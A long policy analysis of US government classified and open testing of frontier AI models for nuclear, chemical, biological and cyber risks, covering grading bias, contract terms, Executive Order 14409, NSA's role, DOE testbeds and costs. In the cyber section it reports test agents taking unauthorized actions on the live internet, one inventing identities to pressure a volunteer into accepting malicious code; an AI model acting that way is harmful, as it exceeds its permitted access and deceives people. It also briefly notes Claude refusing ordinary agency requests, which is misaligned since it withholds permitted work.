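The usual reply is that people who never use a model make poor testers. A scientist who has spent a year getting good answers from Claude knows how to phrase a problem, when to give the model a tool and when a confident answer is unfounded. Commercial use also pays for secure computers and authorizations that testers can share, and it gives developers a reason to cooperate. Unlike an auditor, who is paid by the company under review, a laboratory with a normal license pays the developer. A customer about to use a model for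 warhead simulations also has good reason to want its faults found.

This reply gives a convincing reason to choose testers who have experience using the model, but it doesn't show that the people who decide whether the model is dangerous should report to managers who need it. A laboratory could have its most experienced users draw out the model's answers and have other people grade them.

Bias could also favor alarming results. A laboratory that wants a larger testing budget gains from them, and a government that is fighting a developer might welcome a finding that embarrasses it. During the lawsuits, government lawyers repeatedly brought up a 2025 episode in which Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed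 the problem. A developer that sees a support request used as evidence against it may hesitate to hand over a version with its safeguards removed.

### Safeguards against bias

The national laboratories are federally funded research centers, which federal rules have long required to operate objectively and independently and to be free from organizational conflicts of interest. The main criminal law on personal conflicts bars federal employees from official matters in which they have a financial stake, but it generally does not cover the contractors' employees who staff the weapons laboratories. NNSA could address that gap by requiring graders to disclose shares in AI companies, job offers from those companies, and work on projects that depend on the model being tested.

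Separate reporting lines would deal with pressure from managers. The test team could have its own budget and a head who reports to NNSA's nonproliferation office, while the laboratory's computing and weapons staff bought and used the models. The separation would be imperfect, because both groups ultimately report to the energy secretary, who is also responsible for the Genesis Mission.

Graders could also work without knowing whose model they are judging. A laboratory would mix answers from several developers' models, remove the names and have someone outside the grading team keep the key. It could test for bias by having two randomly chosen experts grade each of, say, 40 answers, with only one of them told which company's model wrote it. If the informed expert were more lenient in 28 cases, the laboratory should suspect bias, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about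 2 percent of the time. People who use Claude all day may recognize its style, however, so a clerk might first have to rewrite the answers as plain lists of technical claims.

Blind grading is the most useful of these measures because it protects against both favoritism and hostility. It doesn't prevent a decision to test one company's models less thoroughly or not at all, so NNSA would also need a fixed rule for choosing which models to test, such as testing each major developer's most capable model twice a year.

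### Contract terms for a dispute

No contract could have stopped Trump from giving the February order. But a testing agreement can make it easier for officials to continue testing lawfully and limit the damage if they have to stop. The table shows what some possible terms might have done in 2026.

| Term | Possible effect in 2026 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing has its own agreement, with no purchase attached | NNSA could have argued that a ban on buying did not apply | The February order covered all use |
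| The laboratory may keep and question an installed copy for a fixed period | Testers could have finished without Anthropic's help | The copy soon falls behind the public product |
| Both sides must still pass on urgent warnings after the agreement ends | Anthropic would have heard about a danger found in February | Someone has to clear the warning for release |
| Officials may use test results only for safety decisions | Anthropic could have shared weaker versions of Claude with less fear | A court or Congress could still demand the results |
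| The government gives the developer its evidence of a new jailbreak, and CAISI checks it within days | CAISI's review might have come before the June shutdown | Officials will want an exception for emergencies |

The right to keep an installed copy would be the most valuable. The California court found that a deployed copy of Claude does not change and that Anthropic cannot switch it off, so keeping one is technically simple. A laboratory with such a copy needs only permission and its own staff to complete a test. The usual rules on using and destroying the weights would still apply.

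The warning clause protects the public most directly. If a weapons scientist had found a dangerous answer on February 26 and NNSA had stopped work a few days later, the finding could have stayed on a classified computer while millions of people kept using the model. The agreement should require a named official to pass on such a finding whatever the state of relations, and authorize that official to do so without asking the White House.

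Suspending an agreement is much better than ending it, because a partnership that has to start again with new clearances could miss several generations of models. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, and DOE withdraws individual clearances once the holder's work ends. If the parties suspend the work, keep the questions and transcripts, and set a date to review the decision, they can restart within weeks.

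Courts would be of limited help enforcing any of this. They rarely order the government to perform a contract, and the government is generally not liable when a measure that applies to everyone incidentally breaks one. A measure aimed at one company, like the June directive, would be easier to challenge, but Anthropic waited more than five months for its main victory in California. Congress could better protect testing by stating in law that a ban on buying a developer's products does not cover safety tests of them.

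## Chemical, biological and cyber testing

Besides nuclear risks, testers look at whether frontier models might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or break into computers. The weapons laboratories work on all of these subjects. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, predicted that OpenAI's work with the laboratories could transform how AI systems guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

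The nuclear arrangement exists because few people outside the government are allowed to know whether a model's answer about weapon design is right. That is much less true of chemical, biological and cyber subjects. The last column of this table is a judgment based on what is secret in each field.

| Danger | Where the expertise is | How much is secret | Who leads the testing | What a classified test adds |
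|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (for reference) | The weapons laboratories | Most design detail, from the moment it exists | NNSA | The ability to grade answers on weapon design at all |
| Chemical | Industry, universities, Army and national laboratories | Some: newer agents, gaps in defenses, intelligence on who wants weapons | No single agency; CAISI tests models, and DOE says it coordinates assessments | Judgment on a few rare agents, and realistic threats |
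| Biological | Universities, companies, hospitals, some government laboratories | Little: biodefense gaps, intelligence, some records of old weapons programs | The same as for chemical | Realistic threats, and a safe place to keep alarming results |
| Cyber | Security companies, AI developers, independent researchers, the National Security Agency (NSA) | Government hacking tools, unpublished software flaws, some codebreaking | NSA decides which models need scrutiny; CAISI also tests | Realistic targets, and flaws that no model has read about |

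### Why biology and chemistry are mostly open

No law makes biological information secret from the moment it exists. The government can classify it only under the president's general order on classification, which forbids classifying basic research that has no clear link to national security. Federal rules on dangerous germs mainly restrict who may possess them and leave people free to read and write about them.

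In 2011, research teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board asked the researchers and two journals to leave out key details. Unlike the government in the *Progressive* case, the board had no law like the Atomic Energy Act to back its request. Within months, it reversed its position after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and both journals published in 2012.

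Most of the people who can judge a model's answers about biology are outside the government too. In 2024 NIST asked the public for advice on the safety of AI models for chemistry and biology. Among those who responded was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), which had 25 years of experience in biosecurity and staff from science, medicine, public health and law. A public request for advice on testing models' knowledge of warhead design would have drawn very little, because experts could not lawfully share most of what they know.

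Some biological knowledge is secret. The United States ran an offensive biological weapons program until 1969, and its records include methods that failed as well as ones that worked. Government laboratories study weaknesses in vaccines and detectors, and intelligence agencies know something about who is looking for weapons. Cleared experts could use this knowledge to choose more realistic tasks, and could also classify the results. The presidential order on classification allows officials to classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something new. A detailed chart of where each commercial model most helps a bioweapons project would be a good candidate.

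Chemistry is similar, though the government holds somewhat more of the expertise. The chemistry of the older nerve agents is decades old, and much of it has been published. Specialists at the Army's chemical and biological center in Maryland and at Livermore know more about newer agents and how to detect them. But Anthropic could find chemistry experts to rate Mythos 5.1 and publish their scores, which it has never done for nuclear weapons.

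Developers can also keep test questions private without security clearance. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) combines public tests of biological and chemical knowledge with private ones, including some on workflows that correspond directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. Like classified tests, private tests keep the answers out of models' training data. They lack the knowledge that only governments have, but that knowledge is a small part of biology.

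Public tests have become less useful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used existing public tests and found that most models exceeded its thresholds for hazardous biological and chemical knowledge and had inadequate safeguards. It warned that fixed tests could make such thresholds obsolete within months. It also did not assess whether models could run biological research on their own, because it lacked a method for doing so. Both problems call for better tests, which need not be secret.

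Responsibility for classified tests in these fields is unclear. In NSM-25, Biden asked DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's institute to plan classified chemical and biological evaluations, with a pilot project at DOE. Trump rescinded the memorandum, which ended that assignment and the nuclear one.

### The OpenAI and Los Alamos study

The best-documented test of a biological risk by a national laboratory was public. On July 10, 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of whether a model could help people with physical laboratory work (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's earlier tests had used written answers, but it pointed out that someone can describe a procedure correctly without being able to carry it out.

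The plan was to give GPT-4o, including a voice system that OpenAI had not yet released, to experts and novices. They would perform harmless tasks, such as growing cells or putting foreign genes into bacteria, as substitutes for more dangerous work. OpenAI expected this to be the first experiment of its kind with models that can process images and audio.

In December 2025, Los Alamos scientists reported a smaller study in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. All 10 participants were Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. Five, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT with the o1 model as well as the internet. The other five had only the internet. Over about three days, each participant tried to get *E. coli* bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Those who failed could try a second time.

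| Result | ChatGPT and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as the one in the first row about 52 percent of the time. In the other rows the groups differ by one person, the smallest gap possible when the total number of successes is odd. The researchers called the results consistent with uplift and said that measuring it would take more participants. Five months earlier, Los Alamos had written much more confidently in its newsletter that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

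Two features of the design make the comparison harder to interpret. A biologist helped participants who got stuck, so the control group had more than the internet to rely on. The task was also too easy to show much uplift from a model, since most of the control group eventually finished it without one. For future trials, the researchers suggested shortening the time, withholding some ingredients or mislabeling samples, so that participants would have to work out what had gone wrong.

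The researchers' observations may be more useful than the scores. Volunteers in early trials found the voice and video features distracting, and the model kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to text and to o1, which largely fixed the problem, but o1's long answers slowed people down. A written exam would not have revealed any of these difficulties. The researchers proposed that developers could make misuse harder by having their models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This would also deprive many honest students of help.

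OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice, and Los Alamos paid for the work from its own research budget. The published work used standard materials and apparently no secrets, so a university with a suitable laboratory could have done the same.

In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site reported a later, larger trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half of them could use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the core tasks needed to build a virus, although the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 comparisons. Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided result if the comparisons were independent, but they involved the same people, so a few talented participants could have influenced many of them.

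By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. Together, the trials suggest that by early 2026 models had removed much of the knowledge barrier but less of the practical one. Newer models may have changed that, but only new trials can show it.

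Less is known about later chemical and biological tests by national laboratories. Their experts can join CAISI's work through the TRAINS Taskforce, but no public report gives a laboratory's findings on a current model.

### Executive Order 14409

Cyber testing has a much clearer legal basis. Its present form came out of a disagreement within the government. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) cited reports in May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department both wanted to handle model evaluations. Trump canceled the signing of one draft of the executive order hours beforehand, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. That draft provided for 90 days of early government access, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The final version allowed 30 days,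 a change that White House adviser David Sacks said would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.

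A developer can ask for a decision on a model it is still building. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public release may come later still.

Developers can choose whether to provide access to their models, but the NSA can test a model that is already on the market and label it without the developer's agreement. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, but customers and insurers could treat a covered model as riskier, and its developer could not see the test that led to the label.

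Section 3 does not name DOE. Other agencies may take part "as appropriate", so the laboratories can be included but do not have to be. The section also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold and need no scrutiny under the order, even if it were highly capable in virology or weapons physics.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the program could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short. The report also warns that a government collection of sensitive details about many companies' models would attract spies.

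A classified cyber test has some advantages over an open one. NSA can imitate real military networks or foreign hackers' methods without revealing where the weak points are. It also knows of unpublished software flaws. If a model finds one, it has almost certainly discovered the flaw itself rather than remembered it from training. Open testers can get some of the same benefit by planting new flaws in ordinary programs, though these may be easier to find than natural ones.

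An isolated classified network would also keep a misbehaving model from reaching outside systems. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), one agent invented online identities and pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the figure does not reflect ordinary use. But an unclassified laboratory can also build a disconnected network. The institute published what happened, which let other testers learn from it.

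### The August 2026 framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the order's August deadline and went over it with companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that those who attended agreed to the framework. The White House has not released a list of participants, and a company's agreement to the framework does not mean it has handed over a model.

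News reports describe only part of the framework. It applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition was clearly defined. Companies should submit a model when it is almost ready for launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the developer's staff may have only limited access to the model during the review.

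That last rule would be a substantial change if the government enforces it. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks before they sell it, and a model that can attack other companies' servers can do so during that time. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Limiting staff access would reduce this risk, but it would also make the 30 days more expensive for developers and could discourage them from volunteering.

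The framework leaves out open-weight models. On the day officials told the companies about this exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that the government wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. NSA can download Chinese models like anyone else, so the exclusion matters more for new American ones, which their developers cannot recall after release if a later test finds a problem.

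People who otherwise agree on little criticized the program. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led system, said that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Congress had already begun asking about secrecy in June, when the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

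### What NSA has said since

NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on August 27, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* noted that Kosiba did not name any participating company or say whether NSA had received an unreleased model. "Access" could mean several things. NSA was already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Like the weapons laboratories, NSA both uses and tests these models. It also sets the standard it applies, and critics consider these combined roles too much authority for one agency.

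In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. According to VandeHei, the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption, and that the administration had asked them to pause that work. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies did.

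NSA denied part of this two days later, in a statement quoted in Lotz (2026), *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. It said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies against foreign spies who target their models, research and staff. The quoted statement does not mention a particular model or the reported request for a pause. The denial and much of the report could both be accurate, since a company that held back one product for a month at NSA's request might continue its research at full speed.

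If the report is right, the voluntary system has become stricter in practice than the order as written. The order does not authorize a veto, but a developer may find it hard to refuse a request from an agency that also protects it from spies and buys its products. In June the government had also shown that it could use export controls to take a model off the market. VandeHei did not name the rejected models or explain why they were rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the secret tests stopped something dangerous or only delayed it.

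### DOE's open testing for the power grid

In April 2026, DOE's cybersecurity office and Livermore launched DOE's own cyber testbed for AI models, called Mjölnir. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), electric utilities and technology suppliers can upload AI models that they use to plan or run the grid, then attack them. For example, a utility might test whether false sensor readings could cause its model to underpredict demand on a hot afternoon. The results show whether a model behaves unsafely under attack or leaks private data, and how it compares with alternatives.

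Mjölnir mainly tests whether a model is safe to rely on. Stormbreaker, which followed in July, also tests how language models and agents could help an attacker. It puts them in simulated power systems with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways testers can use it.

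In one method, testers change one part of the setup at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the simulated network. Suppose an agent takes control of a simulated substation in 10 of 100 runs, but in 45 of 100 when testers give it the equipment manual. Since nothing else changed, the manual probably accounts for most of the increase, and the manufacturer might decide to stop posting it online. In another method, testers make a scenario harder until the model fails, so the test does not become saturated the way fixed question sets do.

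Utilities, equipment makers and other laboratories can ask to use Stormbreaker. Wide access makes sense because thousands of companies run parts of the grid and each has to fix its own equipment. Engineers at a rural electric cooperative who have no clearances could not use a classified finding from Livermore to protect their systems.

The same laboratory therefore runs open tests on the grid and has weapons scientists with the knowledge to run classified tests on warheads. Its grid specialists could probably help improve NSA's benchmark, since few NSA analysts are likely to have spent their careers on substations. DOE has not said whether Stormbreaker contributes to the benchmark.

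### Whether the nuclear arrangement can be copied

As far as outsiders can tell, the nuclear arrangement works because one agency has the experts, the law defines which information is secret, and few people have innocent reasons to ask for the dangerous details. Each of these conditions holds less well in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

NSA comes closest to being a single expert agency. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency capable of red-teaming the best models. That claim seems too strong for ordinary hacking, because CAISI has tested leading models' cyber safeguards and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June shutdown. The Federation of American Scientists also lists government-funded research centers with the relevant skills, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory. VandeHei's claim is more plausible for codebreaking. In the 1970s, NSA and a few IBM engineers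 knew a powerful way to attack ciphers and kept it secret while they designed a federal encryption standard to resist it. Academic researchers did not publish the method until about 1990. NSA's lead in codebreaking may be shrinking, however, because in December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

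Biology has no comparable agency. A government that wanted the best graders would have to recruit them from universities and companies, and would lose many if it required clearances first. It would do better to pay for large open trials like Active Site's and have a few cleared experts compare the results with what intelligence agencies know.

Cyber testing also lacks a clear legal boundary. A correct warhead detail can be Restricted Data even if a chatbot writes it, but no such category covers software flaws. If NSA discovers a flaw and a student finds the same one a year later, NSA's file is secret but the student may publish. Confirming a model's answer is still a problem, as it is with nuclear information, because an official who told a developer that its model had found a flaw on NSA's list would reveal part of the list.

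Secrecy does more harm in cyber testing than in weapons testing. A software company can repair a flaw once somebody reports it, and the model's discovery is then nearly harmless. Weapons scientists have no equivalent repair, because the dangers they study follow from the laws of physics. Suppose a model finds 20 serious flaws during a classified test and reviewers take 60 days to clear the report. Millions of computers would stay vulnerable two months longer than necessary, and another model might find the same flaws in the meantime. The NSA also has a reason to delay, since it uses unrepaired flaws for spying. The order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, and findings from any classified test should go there quickly.

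The third condition, a narrow set of harmful topics, matters most for what developers do after a test. Very few users discuss nuclear subjects, but many use chatbots to write software. Suppose, for illustration, that out of a million conversations, 100 concern nuclear subjects and 300,000 concern programming, and that a filter for each subject wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. The nuclear filter would block about one harmless conversation, and the programming filter about 3,000. Many of those 3,000 would come from engineers trying to make their own systems safer, because finding a flaw in order to fix it looks much like finding it in order to attack.

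Biology falls between the two. Most people who ask how a virus infects cells are students or researchers, and the steps for making a vaccine overlap with those for making something harmful. Warning signs about the person asking, like those that NNSA wrote for Anthropic, could still help. Intelligence officers might know which combinations of requests have been signs of real plots, and could give developers an unclassified list of them without testing any models in secret.

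## Cost and capacity

NNSA has no separate budget line for testing AI models. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* places the work inside Nuclear Threat Science, a program that also studies homemade nuclear devices and stolen foreign weapons. The program received $148 million for fiscal year 2026, and DOE requested $200 million for 2027. To work out what one classified test costs, people outside the government have to add up its parts, using published prices for some and estimates for the rest.

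### What each part costs

Secure rooms for classified work (SCIFs) cost more than ordinary offices because they need alarms and radio shielding, and because security staff watch the builders throughout construction. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives general estimates of about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complicated ones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a general range of $350 to $1,000. The Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts from the local price of a plain office and adjusts it for security features and security labor, so the same room can cost quite different amounts in Livermore and Los Alamos.

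A 1,500-square-foot suite, probably enough for one test team, would cost $750,000 to $1.5 million at Plante Moran's prices. A weapons laboratory may already have a suitable room, but another project would have to give it up.

A background check can cost much less than a new employee's idle time while waiting for a clearance. DCSA (2025) charges agencies outside the Defense Department $5,890 for the investigation behind a Q clearance, or $6,361 for priority service, and $455 for the one behind an L. Checks abroad add $990, and continuous monitoring costs $83.40 a year. At $203,000 a year in pay and benefits, someone who waited DOE's average of 141 days with nothing useful to do would cost about $78,000, or 13 times the price of a standard Q investigation. Jones's *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs* also counts unproductive waiting as an expense.

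The $203,000 figure comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which requests $16.1 million more for CAISI. The money would add 34 positions, which NIST expects to fill gradually, so they would equal 25 full-time workers in the first year. That is about $642,000 per full-time worker, but less than a third of it is pay and benefits. The rest would pay for research contracts, equipment, communications and other services.

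These two figures can stand in for the weapons laboratories' own labor rates. A laboratory charges for overhead such as guards, buildings and managers on top of a scientist's pay, so a reasonable estimate for an experienced scientist is $400,000 to $650,000 a year. A classification reviewer probably costs about the same.

Computing is the least certain cost. NNSA announced its new Amazon cloud without giving prices. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 21 large AI chips, so 32 would leave some memory for conversations. At an assumed $5 to $15 per chip-hour, keeping 32 chips available all year would cost $1.4 million to $4.2 million.

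The developer also spends about $63,000 to $125,000 per test, assuming two of its engineers work on it for three weeks and each costs the company $500,000 to $1 million a year (another estimate).

### A budget for one team

One team might consist of three subject experts, two elicitation specialists, a systems engineer, a manager and a classification reviewer. If it takes three weeks per test and works 48 weeks a year, it can do 16 tests a year. Amounts below are in millions of dollars.

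| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-time costs** | | | |
| Secure room, 1,500 square feet | 0.75 | 1.50 | Published price range; estimated size |
| Investigations for eight staff and two developer liaisons | 0.06 | 0.07 | Published prices |
| Installation and authorization of the computer system | 0.20 | 1.30 | Estimate: six months to two years of one person's work |
| First set of secret questions | 0.40 | 1.95 | Estimate: one to three years of one expert's work |
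| *Total* | *1.41* | *4.82* | |
| **Costs every year** | | | |
| Seven laboratory staff | 2.80 | 4.55 | Estimate |
| Classification reviewer | 0.40 | 0.65 | Estimate |
| Computing, 32 chips | 1.40 | 4.20 | Estimate |
| Developers' engineers | 1.00 | 2.00 | Estimate; the developers pay |
| *Total* | *5.60* | *11.40* | |

With one-time costs spread over five years, the total is $5.9 million to $12.4 million a year, or roughly $370,000 to $770,000 per test. Pay and overhead for laboratory staff make up about half of the total, and the secure room accounts for 2 or 3 percent.

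The budget covers red teaming and fixed questions but no uplift trials. A two-day trial with 100 cleared scientists would cost another $330,000 to $540,000 at the same rates, which could double the price of a test.

CAISI's spending offers a rough check on the estimate above. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that Congress set aside $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. CAISI completed its first 40 or so evaluations in 21 months, which at that rate would have cost $17.5 million, or about $440,000 per evaluation. The agreement between the two estimates is partly luck, because CAISI also does research, its earlier budgets may have been different, and many of its evaluations were probably unclassified.

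NIST's target for 2027 is eight published evaluations if CAISI gets the funding increase and four if it doesn't, which works out at $4 million for each extra report. That figure overstates what each report would cost, because most of the money would pay for unpublished work.

### The money available

NIST wants to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million, including $11 million of new money for rapid testing. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation (Gates and Szakal, 2026), put the total at $28 million. The increase would have to compete with NIST's other work, because the House proposal at the time cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs by 14 percent from the 2026 level. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), but Congress would have to appropriate the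 money separately.

NNSA also has a $28.4 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating old computer systems. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* lists three uses without giving the amount for each: wildfire tracking, a tool for assessing radiation accidents, and infrastructure for building and testing AI models. NNSA must pay back the whole sum, as FedScoop's *NNSA leans on TMF funds to make progress on Genesis Mission goals* (2025) reported, so the award brings spending forward without adding to it.

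The law also restricts how the weapons laboratories can use their money. Under the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration*, NNSA may spend its funds for AI research, programs and computers only on its nuclear security missions. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §6340*, the laboratories can still help other programs if a body outside DOE pays the full cost and the help does not disrupt nuclear work. If this limit covers safety testing, as seems likely, NNSA could not use its AI budget to test whether a model helps someone create a virus or carry out a cyberattack, and CAISI or another agency would have to pay.

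### How many teams six developers need

If six developers each release six major models or updates a year, and the government tests every release for three kinds of risk (nuclear, chemical and biological, and cyber), it needs 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 tests a year. Seven teams that can each do 16 tests a year could do 112, so they would be busy 96 percent of the time. They would cost the government about $32 million to $66 million a year.

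Seven teams would quickly fall behind, although their annual capacity appears sufficient. Teams cannot save unused time from quiet months for busy ones, and the program has room for only four extra tests a year. If releases bunched together and left eight tests waiting, the teams would need about two years at the usual rate to clear them.

The delay depends heavily on the number of teams. If tests arrive one at a time at random and each takes exactly three weeks, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait before a test starts of more than five weeks with seven teams and about five days with eight. The real waits would be longer because each release brings three tests at once.

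Releases also tend to bunch because a company whose rival has just released a better model has a strong reason to bring its own release forward. If all six developers submitted models in the same week, the government would have 18 tests to run. Seven would finish on day 21, seven more on day 42 and the last four on day 63.

If the 30-day window for voluntary cyber testing applied to all three risks, 11 of the 18 tests would finish late. Each test has to start within nine days of the model's arrival to finish on time, so no team could run two in that time. Meeting the deadline for all 18 would take 18 teams, which would sit idle more than 60 percent of the year. Fire departments accept such idleness because a late response is useless, but a testing program would have trouble defending it to Congress.

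The assumption of three weeks per test may be optimistic. NNSA's first pilot ran for about 10 months and covered two Claude models, according to Axios. Much of that time was probably spent learning how to test a model, and some may have been spent waiting. But if each test took five months, a team could do about 2.4 a year, and 108 tests a year would need 45 teams.

### What limits the number of tests

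The number of tests depends on which runs out first: money, cleared experts, computing or cooperation. The next table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time in the seven-team program.

| Change | Tests completed in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 108 |
| The budget doubles, but the laboratories have no more experts to assign | 108 |
| The experts on two teams return to other work | 80 |
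| Each test takes four weeks | 84 |
| The secure computers can run only three tests at a time | 48 |
| Two of the six developers decline to take part | 72 |

In late 2025, NNSA blamed its computers for slow testing. According to the Technology Modernization Fund, the agency's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The cloud that NNSA opened in June 2026 may have eased this shortage. Seven ordinary tests running at once would need 224 chips, about 9 percent of the Grace Hopper chips in Venado. Tests involving large teams of AI agents would bring the shortage back. A test that needed 1,600 chips would take up most of a machine like Venado for three weeks, so the machine could run only 16 such tests a year even if scientists used it for nothing else.

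Experts are probably the tighter limit on nuclear tests. In the example, 36 of the 108 tests are nuclear, which would require three teams with nine subject experts in total. Running six nuclear tests at once would require 18 experts in the same month. The Nuclear Threat Science budget could pay for at least 200 people at the rates estimated above, but NNSA depends on people with the same skills to assess and certify existing warheads and develop new ones (GAO 2026). They also advise on foreign weapons and emergencies. The Department of Energy's priorities for 2027 include developing and keeping nuclear experts who can evaluate frontier models, which suggests it does not yet have as many as it wants.

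Elicitation specialists may be harder to recruit than physicists. CAISI has requested $143,913 to $169,279 a year for each AI research scientist, and leading developers pay several times that. Some people will accept the lower pay for the sake of the work, especially for a year or two, but a laboratory that relied on them would continually have to hire replacements and get them security clearances.

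For the other risks, money runs out before the supply of experts does, because most of the experts work outside the government and would take paid assignments. The 72 chemical, biological and cyber tests would cost $21 million to $42 million a year, excluding the developers' share. That is about two to four times the new money NIST requested for rapid testing.

Extra spending cannot make up for a lack of cooperation. A laboratory cannot test an unreleased model if the developer withholds it or the White House orders agencies to stop using it. Testing unreleased models therefore depends first on cooperation, then on expert time for nuclear risk and money for everything else.

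### Ways to test more models

Several changes would let fewer teams cover the same 36 releases. The numbers of teams in this table rest on invented but plausible assumptions.

| Change | Assumption | Teams needed | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared classified hosting | Installation time falls by a week per test | 5 | Independence from one cloud; a break-in could expose several companies' weights |
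| Automated secret questions for every release | Each set takes a team one day, and a quarter of the results lead to a full test | 3 | Dangers that no question covers |
| Unclassified screening first | Half of the cases need no classified test | 4 | Models that are weak on the screen but strong on secret questions |
| Full tests only after a jump in ability | Half of the releases qualify | 4 | Small gains and new tools that the trigger misses |
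| Other federally funded research centers | They take all 36 cyber tests | 5 at the laboratories and 3 elsewhere | Consistent methods, and some speed |

Shared hosting would save money as well as time, because three teams testing the same release for different risks could use one installed copy of the model. However, Amazon, which owns the cloud, also develops AI models, so its competitors may want proof that its staff cannot access their models' weights. A failure or a contract dispute could also stop every test at once, whereas with separate hosting, a broken computer at Livermore would not affect Los Alamos.

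NNSA asked for ideas about AI on classified systems and about forms of partnership with suppliers. It wanted the AI for nuclear weapons work and nonproliferation, but testers could share whatever it buys.

Automated questions save the most expert time, though experts must first spend some time writing them. The questions work best for flagging models that need a full test, such as one that answers twice as many questions as its predecessor. But a model with an unchanged score might still have learned to plan a project or correct its own mistakes, which short questions would not reveal.

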